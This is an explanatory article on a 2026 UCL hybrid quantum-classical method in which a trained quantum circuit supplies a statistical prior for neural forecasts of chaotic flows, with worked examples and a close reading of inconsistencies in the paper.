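# How the 2026 UCL hybrid quantum-classical model for chaotic flows works

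## Why do learned forecasts of chaotic flows drift?

Quantum-informed machine learning (QIML) is a method for forecasting chaotic flows, such as turbulence between two walls. A neural network on an ordinary computer makes the forecasts, and a small quantum circuit supplies a statistical target for its training. Maida Wang, Xiao Xue, Mingyang Gao and Peter Coveney of University College London introduced the method in *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos with Practical Quantum Advantage* (2025). The paper first appeared as a preprint, and Science Advances published it on 17 April 2026, according to SciTechDaily.

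The UCL researchers first simulate a flow on an ordinary computer and save snapshots of it. They then train a quantum circuit, once, until its measurement outcomes follow a probability distribution taken from those snapshots. They call the result the Q-Prior. Next, they train a classical network to predict each snapshot from the one before it, adding a penalty to its loss (the number that training reduces) when the predictions' statistics depart from the Q-Prior. After training, the network forecasts alone. Coveney, interviewed for the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre's *Better Forecasts and more detailed Models* (2026), described the quantum part as light and said that the classical predictor "does the heavy lifting on a GPU".

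The authors test this on three increasingly difficult systems: the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of pattern-forming instabilities; Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid under a wave-shaped force; and cross-sections of a three-dimensional turbulent channel flow. On all three, they report that the same network makes better long forecasts with the Q-Prior than without it. The statistical target is meant to address the way such networks fail when they forecast far ahead, which is only partly due to chaos.

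### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average while the state stays within bounds. The usual simple example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the map gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and so on, without ever settling into a cycle.

Each step multiplies a small shift in the starting value by roughly the slope of the curve, |4 − 8x|. That factor is 4 at either end of the interval and 0 in the middle, so a gap between two trajectories sometimes shrinks. Its long-run growth depends on the average of the factor's logarithm over many steps, called the Lyapunov exponent. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, uses a positive value as the mark of chaos. For almost every starting point of this map the exponent equals ln 2, according to *On a generalization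 of the logistic map*, which means that errors double per step on average. Substituting x = sin²θ shows why. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle and any error in it.

If two trajectories start 10⁻¹⁰ apart, the gap grows by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, in some 33 steps. It is then of order one, about as large as the interval allows. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely, to 10⁻¹³, delays this by only ten steps.

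The Lyapunov time is the time over which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. For the logistic map it is 1/ln 2, or 1.44 steps. Real flows also have a Lyapunov time. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of simulations of three-dimensional turbulence whose starting states differed by 0.1 percent. The difference grew by a factor of e every 1.15 turnover times. A turnover time is roughly how long the largest eddies take to go round. In one pair, the correlation between the two simulations stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times and fell below 0.5 after ten.

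Wang and colleagues forecast Kolmogorov flow 1,000 steps ahead, which they put at around two Lyapunov times of 500 steps each. They expect no method to follow the exact trajectory for much more than one Lyapunov time, so they judge the long forecasts by their statistics. However, their caption to snapshots of the same flow equates 20 steps with 0.20 Lyapunov times, which would make the Lyapunov time 100 steps and the whole forecast ten Lyapunov times long. This discrepancy affects how much of the drift one can attribute to chaos, which multiplies a small error by about 7 over two Lyapunov times and by about 22,000 over ten. If the Lyapunov time is 500 steps, a sufficiently accurate model could still be close to the true trajectory at the end of the forecast.

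### Rollouts and their two failures

A learned forecaster of this kind predicts one step at a time. To look further ahead, it takes its own prediction as the next input and repeats this for hundreds of steps, a process called a rollout. The network's training inputs were all snapshots of the real flow or, as here, of a trusted simulation, but its inputs during a rollout are its own predictions, which contain errors.

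*Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures*, the follow-up paper by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways the rollout then goes wrong. It unavoidably loses the exact trajectory on the scale of the Lyapunov time. It also drifts off the attractor, the set of states that the real flow visits, but this can be avoided. A perfect simulator with a slightly wrong starting state has only the first problem. Its forecast for a distant moment is wrong, but it still describes a flow that could have happened. That is enough for many purposes, including one the paper proposes, which is to generate turbulent inflow, the moving fluid that an engineer feeds in at the entrance of a larger simulation. The inflow has to behave like turbulence, but its exact trajectory hardly matters.

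Dai and colleagues identify three ways their turbulence models drift off the attractor: blow-up, freezing and statistical drift. Their baseline, a common image-to-image network called a U-Net, blew up. Its energy kept growing, and the rollout failed after a median of 21 steps, about one turnover time. A Fourier neural operator, a network that learns maps between whole fields and is also a baseline for QIML, froze instead. Its frames stopped changing while its energy stayed within the physical range. A third model's flow kept changing at normal energy, but its enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, reached twenty times the true value. Energy is therefore an unreliable sign of failure. One of their models kept its energy in range for 674 steps, although its flow had stopped changing at step 86.

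In the channel flow, Wang and colleagues mostly describe forecasts that freeze or become too smooth. Their maps show that the network without the Q-Prior produced almost no turbulent kinetic energy (the energy in the fluctuations around the time average), as happens when a forecast's frames hardly change. The abstract calls these predictions unstable, which suggests blow-up, but the maps don't show that. Most of the classical baselines either relaxed toward an overly smooth, time-averaged field or developed patterns with no physical meaning.

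A network trained on turbulence can end up forecasting a blur, partly because of squared error, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from the truth. Dai and colleagues point out that, beyond the predictable horizon, a model minimises pointwise error by predicting the average of all the futures its input still allows. The logistic map is a simple example. Suppose that after 40 steps nothing useful is left of the initial information. A constant forecast of 0.5, the map's long-run average, then has a mean squared error of 1/8. An exact copy of the map, started with a tiny error, has a mean squared error of 1/4, because two unrelated values differ from each other more, on average, than either differs from the mean. The constant forecast has the lower error even though the real map can never stay at 0.5, since its next two values would be 1 and 0.

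In a fully observed system, this averaging should set in only at long range, since the present state determines the next one. But each snapshot in the channel data is a two-dimensional slice of a three-dimensional flow, and the slice alone does not determine its next state. Some averaging is therefore optimal from the first step, and a rollout feeds the slightly smoothed result back into the network. This probably helps explain why the channel is the case where the network froze. Squared error also gives the finest scales almost no weight, because they carry so little of the energy. In the U-Net of Dai and colleagues, the relative error near the smallest scales reached 304 percent.

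Chaos amplifies errors too slowly to explain the blow-ups. Over the one turnover time in which the U-Net failed, chaos would have increased a 5 percent error to about 14 percent, but the energy in a rollout that blew up grew by a factor of about 7. To find the source, Dai and colleagues nudged states of the flow and compared how the size of the nudge changed after one step of the simulator and one step of the network. The factors below are the size of the nudge after the step divided by its size before.

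| Kind of nudge | Simulator | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Random fine-scale noise | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| The network's own typical error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |

In the real flow, viscosity removes most of the fine noise within a step. The network passes this noise on because no training snapshot contained any, so training never constrained the network's response to it. An error in the direction the network amplifies most nearly triples, while the true dynamics would leave it roughly unchanged.

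A learned model can drift even if its one-step error is low. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (Liu, Zanna and Bruna, 2026) defines two errors for such a model. The first is how badly it predicts single steps from realistic states, and the second is how far its long-run distribution lies from the true one. The second can be large when the first is tiny. For example, a system that switches between two states, A and B, with probability 0.01 per step in either direction spends half its time in each. If a model has the correct probability of leaving A but puts the probability of leaving B at 0.001, each of its single-step probabilities is off by less than one percentage point, yet it spends 91 percent of its time in B.

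It is less clear how much improving one-step accuracy would help. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) links high one-step bias to rollouts that settle outside the true attractor, and low bias to long-run distributions close to the true one. Dai and colleagues found that a model's time to failure correlated with how much it amplified errors, but not with its one-step error. The two findings are compatible because bias introduces error and amplification determines how much that error grows.

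### The invariant measure

A long forecast can still be right about the share of time that the system spends in each region of its state space. For many chaotic systems that share is the same from almost any start, and its mathematical form is an invariant measure. Let T be the rule that carries the system forward by one step, and μ a probability distribution over states. Then μ is invariant if, for every region A,

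μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A).

Here T⁻¹(A) is the set of states that land in A one step later. The equation means that the probability of being in A is the same before and after the step, so the distribution doesn't change even though individual states move.

For the logistic map, the invariant distribution has the density 1/(π√(x(1−x))), which is high at both ends and low in the middle. *Solutions of the Multivariate Inverse Frobenius–Perron Problem* (2021) gives the share of time spent below x as (2/π) arcsin √x. If the interval is divided into ten equal bins, the first takes 20.5 percent of the time, the next four take 9.0, 7.4, 6.7 and 6.4 percent, and the other five mirror them. One can check the invariance on the first bin. The points that land between 0 and 0.1 come from the intervals 0 to 0.0257 and 0.9743 to 1. Each holds 10.2 percent of the probability, and together they hold 20.5 percent,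 the same as the first bin.

The two trajectories that began 10⁻¹⁰ apart disagree completely after about step 33. Over many thousands of steps, however, their values form the same histogram. A forecasting model may still be able to reproduce that histogram long after its predictions have diverged from the true trajectory.

The number 0.75 maps to itself, so a distribution with all its weight on 0.75 also satisfies the equation, but it describes a system that never changes. The relevant invariant measure is the one that typical trajectories fill, which ergodic theory calls the physical measure. A model can match the histogram of this measure and still have the wrong dynamics. Shuffling the values of a long trajectory, for example, leaves the histogram unchanged, although hardly any value now follows from the one before. Similarly, a flow frozen at a single snapshot may still show a realistic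 spread of velocities across space.

A channel snapshot in the QIML paper has 64 × 64 = 4,096 values, so the full invariant measure is a distribution over a 4,096-dimensional space, which is far too large to estimate with a histogram. Researchers instead use summaries of it, such as the distribution of velocities at single locations (a single-site marginal), the joint distribution at k locations (a k-point marginal), or the energy spectrum, which shows how kinetic energy is divided among large and small scales. The follow-up paper classes the first paper's Q-Prior as the single-site case, k = 1, and treats it as an open question which parts of the measure a forecaster needs. Older classical methods, such as DySLIM, also train networks toward statistics of this sort. In QIML, a quantum circuit supplies the distribution.

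### Qubits and the Born rule

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit's state is a pair of complex numbers α and β, called amplitudes, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. When both are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state matching the result. A measurement doesn't reveal the amplitudes, so estimating even their magnitudes requires preparing the same state many times, measuring each copy and counting the results.

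A register of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n bits, 2ⁿ in all: 1,024 for ten qubits and 32,768 for fifteen, the two register sizes that Wang and colleagues use. The Born rule extends the single-qubit case. The probability of measuring the string x is

p(x) = |amplitude of x|².

A quantum circuit starts with every qubit at 0 and applies a sequence of operations, called gates, that change the amplitudes. Some gates have adjustable angles. Changing these angles changes the amplitudes and therefore the probabilities of the 2ⁿ possible bitstrings, so the circuit acts as a random bitstring generator with adjustable probabilities. Each shot, meaning one run and measurement of the circuit, produces one bitstring.

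If each qubit went through only its own gates, the measured bits would be independent. For two such qubits the probabilities multiply, so p(00) × p(11) always equals p(01) × p(10). A state with amplitude 1/√2 on both 00 and 11, and zero on 01 and 10, gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. The first product is then 1/4 and the second is 0, so no pair of separate qubits can produce this state. Such a state is called entangled, and making one takes a gate that acts on two qubits together.

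In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues emphasize entanglement. Separate qubits in superposition can produce all 2ⁿ bit strings, but entanglement lets the circuit represent dependence between locations in the flow. On this point, they compare the circuit with classical models that treat the locations as independent. A plain list of 1,024 probabilities can also represent any dependence among ten bits, but it needs 1,023 free parameters, while the circuit has one or two hundred angles.

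## What does the quantum circuit learn, and how?

The Q-Prior comes from a Born machine, a quantum circuit whose measured bitstrings serve as random samples from a learned distribution. The UCL group builds on a technique that Jin-Guo Liu and Lei Wang developed in *Differentiable Learning of Quantum Circuit Born Machines* (2018) and Benedetti and colleagues developed in *A Generative Modeling Approach for Benchmarking and Training Shallow Quantum Circuits* (2019). An earlier version of the UCL paper, *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Xue and Coveney, 2025), also uses the term "Born machine", but the later version mostly uses "quantum generator".

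Training changes the angles of the circuit's gates until each bitstring appears at about its target frequency. That target depends on what the bitstring represents, which the paper describes in two incompatible ways.

### What a bitstring represents

In their Methods section, Wang and colleagues assign each bitstring to one location on the simulation grid. They want its probability to be proportional to the fluid's speed there. Under this description, the Q-Prior is a map of where the fluid moves fast.

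The supplement's section on training instead describes a one-dimensional histogram of the velocities, with between 1,024 and 32,768 bins. Each bitstring is the number of a bin, and its probability is the share of velocity values in that bin. Under this description, the Q-Prior records how common each velocity is, but not where it occurs.

Take four points across a channel, with speeds of 1, 3, 3 and 1. Two qubits have four bitstrings (00, 01, 10 and 11), which can label either four points or four bins. As a map, the target probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. As a histogram with bins centred on speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, they are 0, 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The two targets also respond differently when the flow changes:

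| Change to the flow | Map of time-averaged speeds | Histogram of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the speeds of the first two points | Changes | Stays the same |
| Double every speed | Stays the same | Changes |
| Replace a speed that alternates between 1 and 3 with a constant 2 | Stays the same | Changes |

The last row matters for the channel flow, where forecasts tended to relax toward a smooth, time-averaged field. Such a field reproduces the map of average speeds almost exactly, but averaging removes the highest and lowest velocities. A penalty based on the histogram would therefore discourage this failure, while one based on the map would hardly do so.

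The register sizes fit a histogram better than a map of grid locations. A histogram can have any number of bins, but giving every location its own bitstring, with none left over, requires exactly as many bitstrings as locations. Ten qubits have 1,024 bitstrings and fifteen have 32,768. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data have 512 points, or 128 after thinning. The Kolmogorov snapshots have 256 × 256 = 65,536 points, the channel slices have 192 × 192 = 36,864, and the forecaster works on a 64 × 64 grid with 4,096. None of these grids has 1,024 or 32,768 points. The paper states that those two numbers match the resolution of the "coarsest flow field", and a 32 × 32 grid would have 1,024 points, but that isn't one of the grid sizes it lists.

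The researchers' classical comparison also suggests this. They trained a C-Prior, the Q-Prior's classical counterpart, on individual velocity values and state that it had the same target quantity as the circuit.

Wang and colleagues are more explicit in the follow-up paper. They define a family of Q-Priors that use q qubits to hold the velocity bin at each of k locations, or kq qubits in all. The original Q-Prior has k = 1, so the whole register describes a single velocity, and ten qubits give 1,024 bins. They also call it "diagonal", meaning that they read the circuit by measuring ordinary 0s and 1s, which reveals probabilities but not the phases of the amplitudes. The new k = 1 prior they train for the channel flow constrains only the overall distribution of velocities.

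Other details support the grid description. The first paper's supplement describes turning the speeds into a distribution over location numbers, then drawing location numbers at random. The researchers also assume a grid when estimating the needs of a weather model, setting aside 20 qubits to address the points of a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. In their public code repository, Wang and colleagues label two of the stored priors "pdf", presumably for probability density function. That suits a histogram, but it could also describe a distribution over locations. The histogram is the more likely target, although the published descriptions are inconclusive.

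Neither target describes how the velocities at two different locations vary together, which limits what entanglement can do here. In a single-site histogram, all the qubits together represent one bin number, and entanglement makes the digits of that number depend on each other. Wang and colleagues write instead that entanglement lets the circuit encode velocity correlations between several points.

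Even a simple histogram can require such dependence. Suppose there are four bins and the velocities are split evenly between the middle two, 01 and 10. The two digits then always differ, so the qubits must be entangled. In a histogram with 1,024 bins, the two bins on either side of the midpoint are 0111111111 and 1000000000, which differ in all ten digits. A narrow peak there requires strong dependence among the qubits, even though it contains no information about correlations across the flow. Representing those correlations requires the multi-site Q-Priors of the follow-up.

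### One circuit or hundreds?

According to the Methods section, the circuit learns the long-run distribution from many snapshots, and the training algorithm takes the whole set as input. The paper's storage calculation, however, includes a separate trained circuit for each of the 1,200 Kuramoto–Sivashinsky trajectories. For the two fluid flows, it includes one circuit per snapshot, or 320 for a single Kolmogorov trajectory and 595 for the channel.

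Each of the 595 channel circuits has 240 angles, for a total of 142,800. The reported figure of fewer than 300 trainable parameters therefore applies to one circuit.

A circuit trained on one snapshot also learns something different from the invariant measure, because a snapshot's histogram changes as the flow evolves and the invariant measure doesn't. If the snapshots are spread evenly over the system's long-run behaviour, the average of their histograms approximates the long-run histogram. The paper's algorithm for training the forecaster takes a single Q-Prior distribution as input, and each forecaster script in Wang and colleagues' repository loads one prior file. Some step must therefore combine the circuits' outputs into one distribution, probably by averaging. The repository has a folder of aggregation scripts, but neither of the paper's two training algorithms includes such a step.

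The number of bins matters more for a single snapshot than for a long series. One velocity component of a channel slice has 36,864 values, or about 1.1 per bin when there are 32,768 bins. Even if every velocity were equally likely, chance alone would leave about a third of the bins empty. A circuit that matched this histogram exactly would mostly have learned the random variation in one snapshot. A circuit with a few hundred angles can't reproduce tens of thousands of random differences between bins, so it probably smooths over most of them. With 1,024 bins, the same slice has 36 values per bin and the problem is much smaller.

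### The layout of the circuit

The circuit always starts with its qubits at 0 and never takes the velocities as input. Training uses the velocities only to calculate the loss, which determines how the angles change. This avoids writing a large dataset into the amplitudes of a quantum state, a resource-intensive step in many quantum algorithms for classical data.

The circuit has three to eight layers. In each layer, every qubit goes through three rotations (Ry, Rz and Rx), each with its own adjustable angle. Controlled-Z (CZ) gates then act on pairs of neighbouring qubits.

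Ry(θ) turns a qubit at 0 into a superposition with amplitude cos(θ/2) for 0 and sin(θ/2) for 1. The probability of measuring 1 is sin²(θ/2), or one half at θ = π/2. Rz shifts the phases of the two amplitudes in opposite directions. This doesn't immediately change the measurement probabilities, but it affects the result when a later gate combines the amplitudes. Rx mixes 0 and 1 as Ry does, with an additional phase. CZ has no adjustable angle and reverses the sign of the amplitude for each state in which both its qubits are 1.

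With three angles per qubit per layer, one can check the parameter counts that Wang and colleagues report:

| Circuit | Qubits | Layers | Reported angles | Qubits × layers × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 10 | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 10 | 6 | 180 | 180 |
| Channel flow, emulator | 15 | 6 | 240 or about 300 | 270 |

The first two agree. For the channel flow, the supplement lists 240 angles in one part and about 300 in another, and neither matches the layout. The ten-qubit circuit run on a quantum processor is also reported to have 240 angles, which would fit eight layers, so the 240 in the fifteen-qubit description may belong to the smaller circuit.

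The Methods section mentions only Rx rotations, but the supplement describes a three-rotation layout. The reported numbers support the supplement, since one rotation per qubit would give the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit 40 angles instead of 120. The example command in the repository also conflicts with the paper, because it trains the Kolmogorov circuit with 15 qubits instead of 10.

### How two qubits become correlated

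A two-qubit circuit is small enough to calculate by hand. The table below shows how its four amplitudes change; their squares are the probabilities. Any rotation not listed has an angle of zero.

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ry(π/2) on both qubits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| CZ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Ry(−π/2) on the second qubit | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | −1/√2 |

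After the first rotations, each bitstring has probability 1/4 and the bits are independent, like two fair coins. The CZ gate then changes one bitstring's amplitude from 1/2 to −1/2. Since (−1/2)² is also 1/4, measuring at this point would still give each bitstring with probability 1/4.

The last rotation turns the sign into a difference in probability. It mixes the amplitudes for 0 and 1 on the second qubit, separately for each value of the first. When the first qubit is 0, the two contributions to 01 cancel and those to 00 add up. When the first qubit is 1, the reversed sign makes the contributions to 10 cancel instead. The resulting entangled state gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time.

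The last rotation belongs to the second layer, because one layer always gives independent bits. Its CZ gates come at the end, where they can change signs but not probabilities. The same is true of the final CZ gates in a deeper circuit, so a circuit with L layers has only L − 1 rounds of CZ gates that affect the measurement. (Read strictly, the supplement's formula puts the CZ gates first in each layer. In that case the first round acts on qubits that are all 0 and does nothing, and the count is the same.)

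The number of rounds limits which bits can depend on each other. If the CZ gates connect the qubits in a line, each round spreads influence by at most one qubit in either direction. The four-layer Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit has three useful rounds, so two of its bits can be correlated only if they are at most six places apart. The first of its ten bits is therefore independent of the last three. If the histogram's bins are numbered in the usual way, the first bit selects the lower or upper half of the velocity range, and the last three select a bin within a block of eight. The circuit therefore can't make the average pattern inside these blocks differ between the two halves. This restriction probably matters little, because a smooth histogram has almost no pattern at that scale.

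### Measuring the mismatch with MMD

Training uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), presented in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton et al., 2012), to measure how far the circuit's distribution is from the target. The MMD compares two sets of samples through a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two samples are. If both sets come from the same distribution, a sample is on average as similar to members of the other set as to members of its own.

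Let x₁, …, x_N be samples from the data and y₁, …, y_M samples from the circuit. The supplement's formula for the squared MMD is

MMD² = [1/(N(N−1))] Σ_{i≠i′} k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + [1/(M(M−1))] Σ_{j≠j′} k(yⱼ, yⱼ′) − [2/(NM)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity between two data samples, and the second is the average similarity between two circuit samples. The formula adds these terms and subtracts twice the average similarity between a data sample and a circuit sample.

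The simplest kernel equals 1 when two samples fall in the same bin and 0 otherwise, so each average is the probability of a match. Suppose the target is the distribution from the example above, (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), and an untrained circuit gives each of the four bitstrings with probability 1/4. Two target samples match with probability 1/2, two circuit samples with probability 1/4, and a target sample and a circuit sample with probability 1/4. The squared MMD is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 0.25. With this kernel, the squared MMD equals the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, which here is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25.

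An estimate from a few samples can be far off. If the data samples are 00, 00, 11 and 11 and the circuit samples are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the formula gives 1/3 + 0 − 1/2 = −1/6, although the true value is 0.25 and a squared distance can't be negative. The form of the loss in the Methods section also compares each sample with itself, which keeps it from going below zero but makes it slightly too high on average. With 20,000 samples on each side, the two versions differ by at most 0.0001 for the same-bin kernel.

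This kernel penalizes a near miss as much as a distant one. If all the data fall in bin 0, the squared MMD is 2 whether the circuit always produces bin 1 or always produces bin 3. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2) for bins a distance d apart, gives 0.79 for bin 1 and 1.98 for bin 3, so the loss falls as the circuit's output gets closer to the data. Smooth kernels are also more practical with many bins. If samples are spread evenly over 32,768 bins, only one pair in 32,768 shares a bin on average, so a same-bin kernel would be nonzero for few pairs.

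Wang and colleagues' definition of the loss requires only that the kernel be "characteristic", meaning that the exact MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The same-bin and Gaussian kernels both qualify, so the requirement doesn't determine how heavily the loss penalizes probability placed near the correct bin instead of in it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an obvious alternative to MMD, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. It is awkward to use with a generator that produces only samples. With 20,000 shots, at least 12,768 of the 32,768 possible outcomes of a fifteen-qubit circuit never appear. Their estimated probability is zero, so the divergence is infinite if any of them occurs in the data. MMD stays finite because it only averages similarities. The training algorithm uses MMD alone, but elsewhere in the supplement the authors write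 that they also compared the circuit's histogram with the data using KL divergence and a measure of how well the histogram preserved the peaks.

The UCL team justifies MMD partly by noting that nobody has a formula for the underlying distribution. This is true of the full invariant measure, but an ordinary computer can build a histogram of single velocities by counting how many values fall in each bin, as the supplement describes. The circuit therefore learns to reproduce a histogram that the team already has, so the histogram itself is an obvious alternative to the Q-Prior.

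Other researchers train much larger Born machines with the same loss. Slim, Monaco and colleagues (2026) used it for a 64-qubit model of particle showers in a calorimeter, a detector that measures energy. *Train on classical, deploy on quantum* (2025) extends the approach to a thousand qubits for a special class of circuits. In both cases, the training runs on an ordinary computer, and the quantum computer is meant for drawing samples from the trained circuit.

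### The training loop

The training algorithm of Wang and colleagues starts by setting every angle to a random value between −π and π. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the circuit with the current angles and collect M bitstrings.
2. Draw N target samples from the velocity snapshots.
3. Calculate the squared MMD between the two sets.
4. Change each angle a little in the direction that reduces it.

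The two-qubit circuit shows how the last step works. If only the final rotation angle, β, varies, the probabilities of 00 and 11 are (1 − sin β)/4 each, and those of 01 and 10 are (1 + sin β)/4 each. At β = 0 all four are equal. At β = −π/2 the circuit gives only 00 and 11, and at β = π/2 only 01 and 10, so changing one angle can move the probability from the outer two bins of a histogram to the middle two.

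With the target again (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) and the same-bin kernel, the squared MMD is (1 + sin β)²/4, which equals 0.25 at β = 0. The slope of this loss determines which way to turn the angle β. A standard rule, which Liu and Wang applied to Born machines, obtains the slope from two more runs of the circuit, one with β raised by π/2 and one with it lowered by the same amount. Half the difference between the two resulting distributions is exactly the rate at which the probabilities change with β.

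Here the two runs give (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), so the rates of change are −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. The slope of the loss is therefore 1/2. If the step size is 1, the algorithm subtracts 1/2 from β and the loss drops from 0.25 to 0.068. The next two steps bring it to 0.028 and 0.015. By then 00 and 11 each have a probability of about 0.44, and further steps move them slowly toward 0.5. In practice, random variation in the samples makes each of these numbers slightly uncertain.

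A real circuit has many more angles, and the rule needs two runs per angle. One update of the 120-angle circuit would take 240 runs, each with its own set of shots. An emulator can calculate the slopes directly from the amplitudes. The researchers used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on the emulator. On the quantum processor they tried several methods, and L-BFGS worked best.

The reported length of training varies. It is 50 epochs, or passes through the training loop, in the Methods section, 400 to 500 in the supplement's section on optimisation, and 300 to 500 in the example commands in Wang and colleagues' repository. The figure of 50 appears in descriptions of the hardware runs and may apply only to them.

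The UCL team repeated the training from different random starting points and reports that the final MMD varied by less than 5 percent across five runs. They also report that about 120 angles were enough for a reliable approximation, though deeper circuits did better on distributions with several peaks or long tails. Once training ends, they fix the angles and save the resulting probabilities as an array of numbers, which the forecaster's training script loads.

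## Which parts ran on a quantum computer?

Wang and colleagues used a quantum processor only for the channel flow. For the other two systems, they trained the circuit on an emulator, a program that calculates what a noise-free circuit would output. For the channel flow, they made one Q-Prior on the emulator and another on Garnet, a 20-qubit superconducting chip from the Finnish company IQM Quantum Computers.

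| Test case | Emulator | Quantum processor |
|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 10 qubits | None |
| Kolmogorov flow | 10 qubits | None |
| Turbulent channel flow | 15 qubits | 10 of Garnet's 20 qubits |

Wang and colleagues explain that such chips need cryogenic cooling, frequent maintenance and recalibration, which makes it hard to train on many datasets. They therefore used the chip only for the flow on which the classical forecasters did worst. A 15-qubit circuit is easy to emulate because its 32,768 amplitudes take up only about half a megabyte, which matters for the later question of quantum advantage.

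The main text is unclear about this division. It says the channel Q-Prior came from superconducting processors and then describes a 15-qubit circuit, but the Methods section limits the hardware runs to ten qubits. A table in the supplement lists the two versions separately. The researchers also tested 15-qubit layouts on IQM hardware, but the table's Garnet entry lists ten qubits.

Neither training the forecaster nor forecasting uses a quantum device. The forecaster trains on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and the training is the same whether its Q-Prior came from the emulator or from Garnet.

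### What "used only once" means

IQM's *Why Practical Quantum Computing Can’t Wait for Fault Tolerance* (2026) describes the processor as used "exactly once, offline". "Once" here means one training period for each flow, which involves many runs of the processor.

During that period, Garnet runs the circuit, and a GPU cluster at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre does the rest of each step in the training loop, including choosing new angles. The researchers train the forecaster only after this loop ends, and the forecaster never uses the chip. Other hybrid methods use the quantum processor throughout the main model's training.

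This separation saves time. It was also chosen because, according to Wang and colleagues, current chips are too noisy and too small to train the circuit and the forecaster together. The forecaster sends nothing back to the circuit. One passage in the supplement describes the quantum and classical parts as a "tightly coupled feedback loop", but that fits only the training of the circuit.

### Shots, epochs and the 11 hours

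The researchers trained the hardware circuit for 50 epochs with 20,000 shots per iteration, the most that Garnet accepts for one circuit. They also tried 8,000 shots and report that this changed the forecaster's performance by less than 5 percent, but they don't say how they measured it. If the shots were spread evenly over 1,024 bins, each bin would get about 20 shots out of 20,000, with a random error of 23 percent, or about eight out of 8,000, with an error of 36 percent. Since performance changed so little, the forecaster apparently doesn't need an accurate value for every bin.

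The reported quantum runtime of under 11 hours is hard to reconcile with the paper's storage calculation, which includes 595 trained circuits for the channel flow, one per snapshot. If Garnet had trained them all, each would have had about 67 seconds, or 1.3 seconds for each of 50 epochs. At one run per epoch, that leaves 67 microseconds per shot, including all communication with the GPU cluster. The chip might manage this speed, but 50 runs are too few to train a circuit with 240 angles, because the optimiser couldn't even test once, for each angle, whether changing it lowers the loss.

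The standard rule for calculating slopes takes two runs per angle, or 480 runs per epoch. Garnet accepts up to 500 circuits in one job, so a single job could hold an epoch's runs. Over 50 epochs, training one circuit would take 24,000 runs and 480 million shots. Eleven hours would allow about 80 microseconds per shot, a plausible order of magnitude for a superconducting chip. With the 400 to 500 epochs that the supplement gives elsewhere, each shot would have only 8 to 10 microseconds. The runtime is therefore consistent with training one circuit on hardware for 50 epochs, or a few circuits if the researchers estimated the slopes with fewer shots, but not with training 595.

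Other details also suggest that the 595 circuits came from the emulator. The storage calculation uses 15 qubits per circuit, as in the emulated version. In Wang and colleagues' code repository, the channel-flow forecaster loads a single file whose name contains "iqm" and "0-9", presumably for the ten qubits. However, the supplement's table lists the full set of Garnet Q-Priors at 2.0 MB, enough for more than 400 saved circuits at about 4.3 kB each. The researchers may have calculated this size by assuming one circuit per snapshot. Most likely, they trained a circuit for each snapshot on the emulator and one circuit, or a few, on pooled data on Garnet.

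It is also unclear how much of the training took place on the chip. The paper's algorithm starts from random angles, but the supplement mentions pre-training with slopes from a simulator, then switching to methods suited to noisy hardware. If the Garnet circuit started from pre-trained angles, training on the chip only had to adjust a solution an ordinary computer had already found.

### From Sirius to Garnet

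The UCL team first tried Sirius, another IQM chip, but training converged poorly. IQM quotes Wang as saying that Garnet had better fidelity and suited the task. The team had also used an IQM machine at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, and moved to IQM's cloud service when that machine had problems.

A gate's fidelity is roughly the share of the time that it works as intended. The medians that Wang and colleagues list for the two chips are:

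| Property | Sirius | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 16 | 20 |
| Fidelity of CZ gates | 98.27% | 99.29% |
| Fidelity of rotations | 99.89% | 99.89% |
| Time for a qubit to decay from 1 to 0 (T1) | 29.3 µs | 39.0 µs |
| Time for a qubit to lose its phase (T2, Ramsey) | 23.3 µs | 7.8 µs |

Garnet's entangling CZ gates have a fidelity one percentage point higher than Sirius's, although its qubits lose their phase three times as fast. The higher fidelity matters because gate errors accumulate. Ten qubits in a line have nine neighbouring pairs, so eight layers, the number that fits the reported 240 angles, contain 72 CZ gates. They also contain 80 rotations if the compiler merges the three on each qubit in a layer into one. Multiplying the fidelities gives a rough estimate that 55 percent of shots on Garnet and 26 percent on Sirius have no gate error.

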